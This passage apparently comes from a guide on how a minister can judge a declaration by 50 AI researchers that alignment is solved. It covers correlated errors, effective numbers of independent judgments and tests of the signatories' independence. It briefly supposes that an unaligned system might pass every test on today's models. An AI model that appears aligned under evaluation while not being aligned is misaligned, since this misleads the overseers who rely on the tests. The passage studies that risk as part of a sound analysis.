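- the signatories' employers, funders, mentors and co-authors
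- their past predictions about AI systems, where the outcome is now known

Companies may refuse to hand over some of this, and employees' contracts may prevent them from supplying it themselves. A refusal leaves the minister unable to check whether anyone copied, but it isn't evidence that they did.

#### How many judgments the declaration is worth

The effective number of independent answers depends heavily on the correlation. The table below assumes that each researcher is right 70% of the time and counts the declaration as that number of independent yes answers. The last column is for a minister who beforehand put the odds at 10 to 1 against such an ambitious claim.

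| Correlation between errors | Effective number | Probability if she started at even odds | Probability if she started at 10 to 1 against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.5 | 99.9% | 99% |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 80% | 29% |

These figures are rough because the formula can misstate the value of unanimity. Still, a minister might lift a ban based on the lower correlation but would have little reason to do so based on the higher one.

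Her staff can't work out how correlated the signatories' mistakes are from the declaration, because all 50 gave the same answer to a single question. For that, the staff need many questions with known answers, and nobody has any about the alignment of systems more capable than people. They could use predictions about existing models instead, but with only 20 predictions, the estimated correlation for any two researchers would typically be off by about 0.2, enough to confuse 0.1 with 0.3. Even if the researchers' mistakes about today's models are unrelated, they might all make the same mistake about later ones.

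*Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000) tested several ways of estimating correlations by judgment. Experience with the subject and training in the method both helped somewhat, and averaging the results of several methods could also help. But no one has experience of how researchers' errors on this question are correlated. The minister should therefore ask for a range of correlations and check whether her decision changes within it.

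#### Findings that should change her mind

The other tests can help her decide which end of the range is more plausible:

| Record | Would raise her trust | Would lower her trust |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Several teams collected their own data with different methods | Nearly everyone relies on one company's audit |
| Working relationships | Signatories have different mentors, employers and funders | Most trained or worked with the same few people |
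| Private predictions | Dissenters can't name any evidence the others have missed | "No" is surprisingly popular, and the dissenters have strong reasons |
| Interviews | People describe checks they made and results that would change their minds | People repeat the same summary and can't answer questions about it |
| Dates | Most changed their minds as they saw new results | Most changed their minds after a leading voice spoke, before seeing the results |
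| Newcomers | Outsiders who expected the technique to fail tested it and changed their minds | The only outsiders are those who already agreed |

Suppose the staff find that 30 of the 50 signatories are one researcher who gave a talk on the claim and 29 people who accepted it after hearing him, without checking it. Another 12 work at one company and rely on its audit. The remaining eight each tested the technique on different models. The declaration then represents at most ten separate judgments: the speaker's, the company's and those of the eight testers. If all ten were independent and right 70% of the time, their agreement would still give odds of nearly 4,800 to 1 that the claim is true.

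However, the ten may share a weakness, because they all studied today's models. Suppose that, if alignment is not solved, the technique still has a one-in-five chance of passing every test on such models, in which case all ten would say yes anyway. Their agreement can then multiply the odds that alignment is solved by at most five, and testing more of today's models in the same way wouldn't raise that limit. A minister who started at 10 to 1 against would end with a probability of no more than 33%.

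To be more confident, she would need evidence that success on today's models carries over to more capable ones. She could fund two teams with no connection to the signatories to look for cases where it doesn't, give them the access they need, and have each report before seeing the other's results. If neither team found any, that would be a kind of evidence the declaration lacked. She would still have to judge whether the systems they could safely test were close enough to the ones she was worried about.
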